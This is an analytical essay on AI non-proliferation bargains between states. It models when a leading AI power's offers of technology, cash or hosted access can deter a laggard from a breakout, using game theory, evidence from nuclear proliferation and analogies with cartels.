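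The example shows that a workable range can exist, but gives little idea of how wide it would be in practice. The range covers only one gap here, though it covers several with other numbers. The leader's margin at that gap is only 0.8, so a slightly larger loss from sharing would end the deal. Real governments would also have to agree on what counts as a unit of knowledge. Stafford and Trager suggest that the leader could hand over all its research up to a certain date, or disclose particular milestones on a schedule.

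*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* also estimates when a leader is too far ahead to bargain. By its formula, a power with an 80% chance of winning the race would still join a treaty if racing carried a 10% risk of catastrophe and winning was worth less than about 1.4 times as much as the agreement. If the leader refused, the paper suggests, the laggard could offer it concessions. The laggard, usually the recipient of benefits, would then be giving up something else as well as its programme.

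### When cash fails and technology works

Stafford and Trager also examine a version in which the leader pays the laggard in money. This appeals to the leader because the laggard stays where it is while the leader keeps advancing. As the gap widens each year, a return to racing becomes less dangerous, so the leader will pay less to prevent it.

Suppose the laggard starts two units behind, the gap grows by one unit a year, and a laggard five units behind would give up racing anyway. When the gap reaches five, the leader has no reason to pay. The laggard can see this coming, and while it is four units behind it may prefer to race before its chance disappears. If the leader expects a race at that point, it has no reason to make the payment that was meant to prevent it. The reasoning runs back to the first year in the same way as in a bargain with a fixed end date, and the leader never pays at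 all. (A lump sum at the start fails more simply, since the laggard can take it and race.)

Sharing technology prevents this because the gap stays at two. The technology that the leader provides to avert the laggard's threat in effect sustains that threat. The laggard is as dangerous in the tenth year as in the first, so the leader has the same reason to keep its word.

Cash can work when discoveries are rare. The leader may then expect to keep paying for a long time even when it is one step from ending the payments, and a laggard that expects this can accept the deal. Stafford and Trager find cases where both kinds of pact work, cases where only cash does, and cases where the cash pact lasts for a while and then ends in a race. Technology has the clearest advantage over cash when ordinary discoveries come quickly but transformative AI is far away. The laggard can then predict fairly well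 when the payments would stop, while a technology pact has many years to run.

In a footnote, they mention that the leader could let the laggard use its technology without showing how it works, for instance through an API. Like cash, such access gives the laggard no help in keeping up.

The model rewards only the state that reaches transformative AI first, so a constant gap is all the leader needs. That gap is not enough for a provider worried about the recipient's weapons, or about the recipient losing control of its own system. A recipient that stays two steps behind a moving frontier will eventually have whatever the provider has today. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) points to one danger in helping the recipient advance. In its separate model of risky technologies, a laggard that is not very capable holds off using them unless it catches up with the leader.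 Stafford and Trager accept that a complete ban may be better for the most dangerous technologies.

### Secret research and secret discoveries

So far, each state in the model can see everything the other does. Two extensions remove this assumption, one for each side.

In the hidden-research extension, the laggard can do research in secret. It cannot openly use what it discovers, so it earns nothing extra until it reveals itself. It may overtake the leader if the research goes well, and it never falls further behind if the research goes badly, because it still receives the leader's older discoveries. The leader can catch the laggard only if the laggard causes a failure, which reveals the research and ends the pact.

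For some parameter values, sharing discoveries that help build transformative AI would lead the laggard to cheat, so the leader refuses the deal. For other values, the laggard prefers to comply. If transformative AI is probably a long way off, secret research means years of spending for a distant chance of winning, while the leader will share its ordinary discoveries for free anyway. In some cases, the laggard would comply even if it could never be caught. A benefit that replaces the recipient's own research therefore has an advantage over other benefits of equal value, because it also makes secret research less useful.

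In the hidden-discoveries extension, the laggard cannot see what the leader has found, so the leader could hide a discovery and keep everything. The states can deal with this by agreeing on a timetable under which the leader hands over one unit every few periods, whether or not it has made progress.

An unlucky leader can miss such a timetable. With a 40% chance of a discovery each period and one unit due every three periods, the leader would discover enough on average but would find nothing in 22% of three-period stretches. A long run of failures could close the gap completely, leaving the leader with nothing to share. The laggard can't tell an unlucky leader from a dishonest one, so it goes back to racing. Even so, Stafford and Trager find that the timetable can work if discoveries are moderately frequent and moderately valuable, and any one of them is unlikely to produce transformative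 AI.

These results come from numerical searches, which show that unmonitored pacts are possible but not that they are common. Each extension also leaves one side fully visible. The paper does not examine a pact in which the laggard hides its research while the leader hides its discoveries, though a real agreement might well involve both. Stafford and Trager expect that governments will often need to be able to detect at least large-scale cheating.

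### Did civilian nuclear help spread the bomb?

Nuclear power provides the main evidence on whether helping a country with one use of a technology leads it towards another. Reactors and weapons require some of the same skills and materials, and governments have exported civilian nuclear technology for 70 years.

In *Spreading Temptation*, Fuhrmann (2009) concludes that countries receiving civilian nuclear help were more likely to seek nuclear weapons and to acquire them. The evidence is a statistical analysis of more than 2,000 bilateral agreements on civilian nuclear cooperation signed between 1950 and 2000. The link covers even training scientists and supplying research reactors, and Fuhrmann considers no nuclear assistance "proliferation-proof".

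In the same year, Kroenig's *Importing the Bomb* looked at a narrower category, sensitive assistance, which means direct help with the hardest parts of a weapons programme, such as bomb designs, weapons-grade material or plants for enriching uranium. Using new data on these transfers, Kroenig found that they were an important factor in which states got the bomb. This is less surprising than Fuhrmann's result, since a state that imports an enrichment plant has skipped much of the work.

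Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow (2014) studied help from the International Atomic Energy Agency instead of from individual governments. They also found a link to weapons programmes, especially for projects on producing and processing nuclear fuel. This result is awkward for anyone who wants to copy the agency for AI, because its job includes preventing the spread of weapons.

Nicholas Miller disputes that civilian nuclear programmes often lead to weapons. In *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017), he finds that countries with nuclear energy programmes were not significantly more likely to seek or acquire the bomb than countries without them. He accepts that such programmes increase a country's technical ability. But he argues that they also attract attention, which makes a parallel weapons project easier to detect, and give the country more to lose from sanctions.

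The running example can illustrate Miller's second point. If benefits add 3 to the breakout gain, a rise of 0.3 in the recipient's yearly benefit can offset this. A country that depends more each year on foreign fuel and spare parts could easily become that much more reluctant to lose them. Whether nuclear help encouraged breakout therefore depends on whether the recipient's ability to break out grew faster than its dependence on the help.

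The studies may disagree partly because they count different things. Fuhrmann counts agreements, which can cover anything from a training course to a power station, while Miller counts countries with energy programmes. A country can sign several agreements without building a power reactor, in which case it gains some knowledge without becoming very dependent.

It is also hard to separate the effect of the help from the reasons for giving it. Fuhrmann found in related work that suppliers favour their allies and the enemies of their enemies, and that democratic suppliers also favour other democracies. A country that shares a dangerous enemy with its supplier has reasons to want a bomb with or without the help. Statistical controls for security threats reduce this problem, but they can't capture everything a government feared.

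Even if the effect is real, most countries that could have built a bomb did not. Stafford and Trager count about 40 countries with the capability, of which nine have nuclear weapons. They also cite evidence in favour of conditional help. Fuhrmann found that joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty reduced the chance that a country would start a weapons programme. India's nuclear explosion in 1974 led most major suppliers to demand nonproliferation commitments in return for civilian technology, and Rebecca Davis Gibbons (2020) found that the prospect of this technology persuaded some states to join the treaty.

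Stafford and Trager see the treaty as an example of the Goldilocks effect. They say the superpowers added the promise of civilian technology because several of the governments objecting to the draft were close enough to a bomb to be worth persuading. American intelligence had judged in 1958 that some could build one within a decade. Most of the others were far enough behind to prefer help with nuclear energy. But the historian Dane Swango, whom they quote, argues that Washington had not committed to helping members when it ratified the treaty, and was willing to help some countries that stayed outside the treaty.

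Together, the studies support treating help with fuel processing and weapons material as much more dangerous than help running a power station. The danger of training scientists is harder to judge. Training leaves a country with lasting knowledge, and Fuhrmann's results give some reason to worry about it, but they can't show how many of the trained scientists went on to work on bombs.

### Which AI benefits help most with breakout?

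AI has no comparable record, so any ranking of benefits has to rest on what a recipient could do with them. The next table ranks the benefits from least to most helpful for breakout.

| Benefit | Help with breakout |
|---|---|
| Finished services, such as a tool that reads X-rays | Hardly any, since users see only the results |
| Hosted access to a general model | Some, because the model can write code and assist research |
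| Model weights | A starting point for building a stronger model |
| Chips | Direct, since chips that run permitted models can often train forbidden ones |
| Training for researchers | Lasting, since researchers can improve methods and teach others |

Hosted access is riskier than its ranking suggests. A recipient can collect a model's answers and train its own model on them, a method called distillation. The provider can watch for this and limit the number of requests, but a large national health service will have legitimate reasons to send many. As hosted models get better at AI research, using one will also become more like employing a team of foreign researchers.

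The danger of sharing model weights depends on which models are already openly available. Sharing a model no better than the best open one adds almost nothing to the recipient's ability to break out, but it also gives the recipient almost nothing of value. Frontier weights would give the recipient much more, because it would avoid the cost of training the model and could train it further.

The most dangerous benefit is usually whichever one the recipient lacks, so chips and training could swap places at the bottom of the table. The imagined middle-sized country has good universities and a national laboratory but is short of advanced chips, so another large data centre would speed up a secret project more than another thousand engineers would. The reverse would be true for a rich country with plenty of chips but few specialists. Two benefits that are harmless separately can be dangerous together,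 so a provider should assess the whole programme before it approves a package.

The safest benefits are similar to the ones that Dennis and colleagues, for other reasons, recommend providing first. They suggest that organisations interested in development could immediately fund basic digital infrastructure and AI applications aimed at the UN's development goals, while governments discuss more ambitious schemes.

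Everyone gains if shared safety research makes the recipient's systems safer, but some of that research also explains how to make models more capable. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), which draws lessons from role-playing exercises about the AI race, lists the risk of revealing this knowledge among the reasons a developer might keep its safety research private. The provider would have to separate the two kinds of knowledge before sharing, which may be difficult when the same experiment produces both.

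### What can the recipient do if the provider stops paying?

A provider would choose the benefits at the top of the table, finished services and hosted access. A recipient has reason to prefer those at the bottom, because if the provider breaks its promise after ten years of hosted access, the recipient has no models, few chips and a laboratory that has done no frontier work in that time. It can threaten to resume its programme, but the provider need not take the threat seriously.

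The recipient can anticipate this when it signs. Suppose hosted access is worth 10 a year, breakout is worth 50 today, and the recipient expects to fall so far behind that the provider will eventually stop providing access. As in a bargain with a fixed end, at least ten years of benefits must remain to deter breakout. If the recipient expects access to end within nine years, it does better to break out at once. Choosing the benefit that helps breakout least may therefore lead the recipient to break out sooner.

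The provider can try to supply the missing assurance in another way. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* calls for very robust technical and institutional measures to make such agreements binding, and notes that the parties would have to cooperate on the technology behind them. *Sharing the AI Windfall*, an essay on American strategy, argues that a state asked to give up something as significant as its own advanced AI programme may want a share of power as well as benefits. It mentions technology, national security capabilities and "control rights". A recipient with a vote on how the provider uses its most advanced systems would have some protection that did not depend on having its own laboratory. But the provider could ignore the vote too, unless doing so brought a penalty or was physically difficult.

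As a compromise, the provider could keep the recipient's capability roughly steady by giving half the benefit of 10 as hosted access and half as chips and training. If each unit of chips and training adds 0.3 to the breakout gain and a tenth of the accumulated addition becomes obsolete each year, the gain levels off at 65. That is below the provider's leverage, which is 80 if it can withdraw the full benefit. The recipient keeps a working laboratory that it could turn back to frontier research, which gives the provider a reason to continue the benefits.

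That margin of 15 has to cover everything else that weakens the bargain. A two-year detection delay would use up the whole margin by cutting leverage to about 65. The provider also could no longer withdraw the full 10 at once, because the recipient would keep the chips already delivered and the skills its engineers had learned.

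## What happens as breakout becomes more valuable?

So far, the breakout gain has mostly been held at 50, except where the provider's own benefits raised it. But AI is improving quickly, so the gain may rise regardless of what the provider supplies. If it grows by 10% a year, it reaches 80.5 after five years, just above the leverage of 80 that comes with a benefit of 10. From then on, the recipient would gain more by breaking out than by complying permanently.

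The recipient may still not break out at that point, because it could do even better by waiting.

### Why would the recipient wait?

If the recipient delays breakout by a year, it collects a benefit of 10 instead of 2, and then gets next year's larger breakout gain, though a year later. If g is the yearly growth of the gain, waiting is better as long as

b − v > K[1 − δ(1 + g)]

With 10% growth, the term in brackets is 0.01, so the recipient loses only 1% of the gain by delaying a year. The extra 8 in benefits outweighs that loss until the gain reaches 800. The table assumes the provider keeps supplying 10 a year.

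| Growth of the gain | When the gain passes 80 | Gain at which the recipient breaks out | When that happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | Year 24 | 98 | Year 34 |
| 5% | Year 10 | 145 | Year 22 |
| 10% | Year 5 | 800 | Year 30 |
| 12% | Year 5 | None | When growth slows |

If the gain from breakout grows by more than about 11% a year (1/δ − 1), the recipient does better by waiting than by breaking out immediately, even if the provider supplies nothing. The gain can't grow that fast forever, and the recipient has a reason to break out when growth slows. Suppose the gain grows by 20% a year for ten years, from 50 to about 310, and then stops growing. Collecting benefits for ten years and then breaking out is worth 180 to the recipient at signing, compared with 100 for permanent compliance and 70 for immediate breakout.

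The provider therefore learns little from a good record of compliance. Suppose it thinks a recipient is equally likely to be content with the bargain or to be waiting for breakout to become more valuable. Both kinds of recipient would comply for the first ten years, so after ten perfect inspection reports the odds would still be even.

Waiting is less attractive if the chance to break out might disappear. Suppose the recipient has a 5% risk each year of losing both that chance and the benefits, perhaps because the provider cuts off its chip supply in a trade dispute. With 10% growth, the recipient would then break out in year 11 instead of year 30. A provider that threatens to close the opportunity may therefore lead the recipient to break out sooner.

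### What should a provider do if it sees a breakout coming?

If both sides expect a breakout in year 30, the bargain can unravel back to the first year, as it can when a bargain has a fixed end date. Real governments could not predict the date so precisely, which would slow the unravelling. But the provider should still decide before signing how the benefit will rise and whether it will be willing to provide the larger benefits.

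With faster growth, the provider may be paying for restraint it would get anyway. In the example with 20% growth, ten years of benefits would cost 65 in present value, even though the recipient would have waited without them. The provider would do better to save the money until growth stops. Deterring breakout would then cost 33 a year, which the provider would pay only if restraint had become worth about 37 a year to it.

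Skipping the first-year payment is risky if the provider has misjudged the growth rate. At 8% growth, an unpaid recipient would gain 1.4 by breaking out immediately instead of waiting a year. A first-year benefit of 3.4 would prevent this, so a small payment can insure against the misjudgment.

The provider can also use the waiting period to make breakout less likely to succeed. If a successful breakout brought the recipient 310, a failed one brought nothing, and the chance of success were 26%, the expected gain would be only about 80. The existing benefit of 10 would then be enough to deter breakout.

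### When the temptation is temporary

The gain from breakout may also jump briefly, for example if a shipment of smuggled chips becomes available or a war distracts the provider. Rotemberg and Saloner (1986) study a similar problem for cartels in *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Price Wars during Booms*. Their 1984 working paper, *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Business Cycles and Price Wars During Booms*, assumes that every firm can see how strong demand is this year, but that this year's demand does not help predict next year's. A boom therefore raises the profit from cheating today without raising the future profits that a cheater would lose.

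Suppose three firms each earn 10 in a normal year and 30 in a boom if they charge the full cartel price, and that half of all years are booms. A firm that slightly undercuts the others takes the whole market for a year, but afterwards competition eliminates everyone's profits. It therefore gains 20 by cheating in a normal year and 60 in a boom. With a discount factor of 0.7, the future profits it gives up are worth about 47, which deters cheating only in normal years.

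The firms can save the cartel by cutting their price in booms until each earns 14. Cheating would then gain a firm 28, the same as the value of the future profits it would put at risk. But if the firms could only charge the full price or compete outright, they would earn nothing in booms. Their future profits would then be worth about 12, so the cartel would fail in normal years as well.

A benefits bargain can adjust in a similar way. Suppose the breakout gain is usually 50 but rises to 90 in one year out of five, at random. The provider could deter breakout by raising the benefit permanently from 10 to 11, or by adding a bonus of about 3.6 only in the years when the gain is 90. The original benefit falls short of deterring breakout by 10 in those years, but the bonus can be much smaller than that because a recipient that breaks out also loses future bonuses. The bonus adds about 0.7 a year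 on average to what the provider gives, less than the permanent increase of 1.

The bonus works only if the provider can tell which years are tempting, because the recipient gains by claiming that they all are. Athey, Bagwell and Sanchirico (2002), in *Collusion and Price Rigidity*, study a cartel in which each firm privately knows its own costs. If the firms are patient, then under fairly general conditions the best arrangement that treats them all alike is for them to charge the same price whatever their costs, because letting low-cost firms charge less would tempt the others to pretend that their costs are low too. Similarly, a provider that can't check the recipient's claims may do better with a flat 11 every year.

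Athey and colleagues also find that less patient firms may need an "escape clause", which lets a firm with unusually low costs cut its price without punishment. The equivalent for AI would be permission to do some forbidden development in a year when breaking restraint is tempting. This is riskier than a temporary price cut because the recipient keeps whatever it learns.

The evidence that cartels weaken in booms is mixed. Estimated cheating in an American railway cartel of the 1880s was worst in 1881, 1884 and 1885. The railways carried 5.1 to 7.7 million bushels of wheat from Chicago to New York in those years, and 2.2 to 4.1 million in the others. But low rates during a price war could have attracted this traffic. The competing lake route was also closed for longer than usual in those three years, but it was closed for almost as long in 1883, when there was no sign of cheating. Green and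 Porter instead attributed price wars in the same industry to unexpectedly weak demand. A later study of manufacturing, *Business Cycles and Oligopoly Supergames*, finds little evidence of price wars in either booms or recessions, although prices in high-margin industries moved against the business cycle more than prices elsewhere.

### Benefits that grow with the temptation

A cartel may become easier to sustain if the temptation to cheat keeps growing. *Collusion Over the Business Cycle* (Bagwell and Staiger, 1997) finds that cartel prices tend to be higher in booms if fast growth this year makes fast growth next year more likely, because cheating now would sacrifice larger profits later. A growing market brings those larger profits automatically, but a provider has to promise the AI a benefit that grows along with the temptation.

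Suppose that the benefit and the breakout gain both grow by g a year, and that the recipient would get nothing after a breakout (v = 0). The growing stream of benefits is worth b/[1 − δ(1 + g)], so the first payment must be at least

b = K[1 − δ(1 + g)]

With no growth, the first payment is 5. With 5% growth it is only 2.75, because larger payments later also deter breakout now. (If the post-breakout payoff were 2 a year, each payment would have to be 2 higher.)

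| Growth of gain and benefit | First payment | Payment after 20 years | Value of the remaining payments then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5 | 5 | 50 |
| 5% | 2.75 | 7.3 | 133 |
| 8% | 1.4 | 6.5 | 233 |
| 10% | 0.5 | 3.4 | 336 |

At signing, each of these streams is worth 50. The faster the breakout gain grows, the less the provider pays at first and the more it owes later. After 20 years of 5% growth, the breakout gain is 133, and the recipient must still expect payments worth that much.

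Whether the provider would honour such a promise depends on how the value of restraint changes. If restraint stays worth 12 a year to the provider, the restraint it could secure by continuing to pay is always worth 108. After 16 years, the payments it still owes are worth slightly more than that, so it would rather stop paying. The recipient can foresee this, so the bargain may fail from the start. But if the value of restraint also grows by 5% a year, the provider would be willing to pay up to 11.3 in the first year and proportionately more later. Such growth is plausible if the gain from breakout is rising because AI is becoming more dangerous to other states.

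Making cooperation safer can increase the benefit of restraint without a payment. Gan considers a pause in which two AI powers also commit to equal safety research. In an illustrative calculation, this commitment lowers the risk of catastrophe during cooperation from 10% to 6.8% and raises each country's payoff from 2.5 to 2.6. The agreement can then last until month 25.5 instead of month 18.9. Unlike a payment, safer cooperation benefits both countries, though they would have to pay any extra cost of checking the research.

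Growing benefits can also attract competitors. *How Should Cartels React to Entry Triggered by Demand Growth?* describes how a cartel's growing market may draw in new firms that make collusion harder. Similarly, a recipient whose demand for AI is growing would become a more valuable customer for a rival supplier.

### What makes the gain grow?

Better AI is the most obvious reason breakout would become more valuable. Mozilla estimates that the length of the tasks closed models can complete grows about 4.5-fold each year. If the breakout gain grew that fast, it would pass 80 in less than four months. But the estimate shows only that the technology is changing quickly, and no capability measure shows what breakout would be worth to a state.

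Better AI in other countries could even reduce the gain from breakout. A system that would give the recipient a military advantage this year may give it none in three years, once its rivals have built something stronger. The gain grows only if the value of what the recipient could build rises faster than other countries' progress erodes it.

Cheaper computing raises the gain from breakout by lowering its cost, but the gain can't exceed the value of the forbidden system. If a system worth 80 costs 30 to build, and that cost halves every two years, the gain rises from 50 to 65 after two years and to 72.5 after four. Extra computing power can also have diminishing returns. Gan's example assumes that doubling the speed of research takes four times as much computing power.

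Growth in the gain would shorten Gan's agreement, because the model keeps the payoff from a successful secret advance at 3.2 while the response window shrinks. If the follower's payoff instead grew by 10% a year, the agreement would fail between months 10 and 11. (This extension is not in the paper.)

The recipient's share of any economic gains also matters. Breakout is less tempting if most of the profits from the country's own AI industry would go to foreign chipmakers and cloud companies. Restraint is more attractive if the recipient can use the provider's AI to raise its own productivity. The provider could therefore offer a fixed share of its AI companies' revenue instead of a fixed sum, so that the benefit grew with the industry. The payments would keep pace fairly well with the commercial gains from breakout, but could fall behind if the military gains grew faster.

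The gain from breakout may rise faster for a country's leaders than for the country. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, shows that a ruling faction may choose a war that is bad for the country if winning would help it stay in power. To apply this argument to breakout, suppose the faction gets 80% of the country's payoff if it stays in power and 20% if it loses power. Its chance of staying in power is 50% under restraint and 90% after breakout, perhaps because the new system helps it watch its opponents. Restraint is worth 100 to the country but 50 to the faction. Breakout is worth only 70 to the country but almost 52 to the faction, so the faction would choose breakout.

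### Changes too fast to pay for

Powell explains why a rapid shift in power can prevent a bargain even when both sides know all the payoffs. Suppose the provider and the recipient divide something worth 1 a year, and a war would permanently destroy 20% of it. The recipient now has a 20% chance of winning. With a discount factor of 0.9, attacking today is worth 6.4 to the provider.

If the recipient's chance of winning will rise to 60% next year, it can then insist on 0.48 a year. Even if the recipient gave up everything this year, the provider could expect only about 5.7 in total, so it would attack. The recipient would like to promise a more generous division later, but would have no reason to keep that promise once it was stronger. Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* describes such a guarantee as worthless once the rising state is dominant, even though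 both sides would prefer the guarantee to war.

In this example, the provider attacks if the recipient's chance of winning will rise above 50% within a year. If the chance instead rose by three percentage points a year, the provider could do better by accepting a gradually smaller share. Powell finds that, in general, bargaining must fail if the shift in one period exceeds what the two sides would save by avoiding conflict.

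This argument applies to AI if a breakout could quickly change the military balance. It also applies in reverse if the recipient expects the provider to get so far ahead that the provider no longer needs the recipient's restraint. Rotemberg and Saloner's model is more useful for brief opportunities that leave the balance of power unchanged.

A slow increase can also cause conflict if deterrence becomes too expensive. Powell cites a 1953 letter in which President Eisenhower worried that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might "drive us to war". Suppose a provider paying the stream with 5% growth could attack at a cost of 100 and permanently end the threat. By year 15, its remaining payments would be worth about 104, so it would rather attack. A recipient that expected this would have a reason to break out before then.

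### When no payment is enough

Breakout might give the recipient lasting dominance over other states. Suppose it could then take 30 a year from the provider forever. The breakout gain would be 300, and deterring it would take benefits of 32 a year. The provider would give at most 27 a year to avoid losing 30, so there would be no deal. Greater patience would not make a deal possible, because a more patient recipient would also value permanent dominance more. A deal would be possible if breakout did enough additional damage to the provider. If the provider stood to lose 40 a year in total, it would give up to 36.

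Even a small chance of dominance can raise the benefit needed to deter breakout. Suppose dominance would be worth 1,000 to the recipient, in addition to the usual gain of 50. If the recipient sees a 1% chance of achieving it, the gain from breakout rises to 60 and the benefit needed rises from 7 to 8. If it sees a 10% chance, the gain is 150 and the benefit needed is 17. A provider that values restraint at 12 a year would find the first benefit worth providing but not the second, and nobody has good evidence about which chance is closer to the truth.

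Learning more about the recipient may not make a bargain possible. Powell argues that Britain made concessions to Hitler in the 1930s partly because it was unsure how much he wanted. As it became more certain, it concluded that he wanted more than it would concede. A provider might similarly discover that no benefits it was willing to give would satisfy the recipient.

In that case, the provider has to make breakout less likely to succeed. With a breakout gain of 150 and a benefit of 10, it would need to stop at least 47% of attempts before they were finished, even if a failed attempt brought the recipient nothing.
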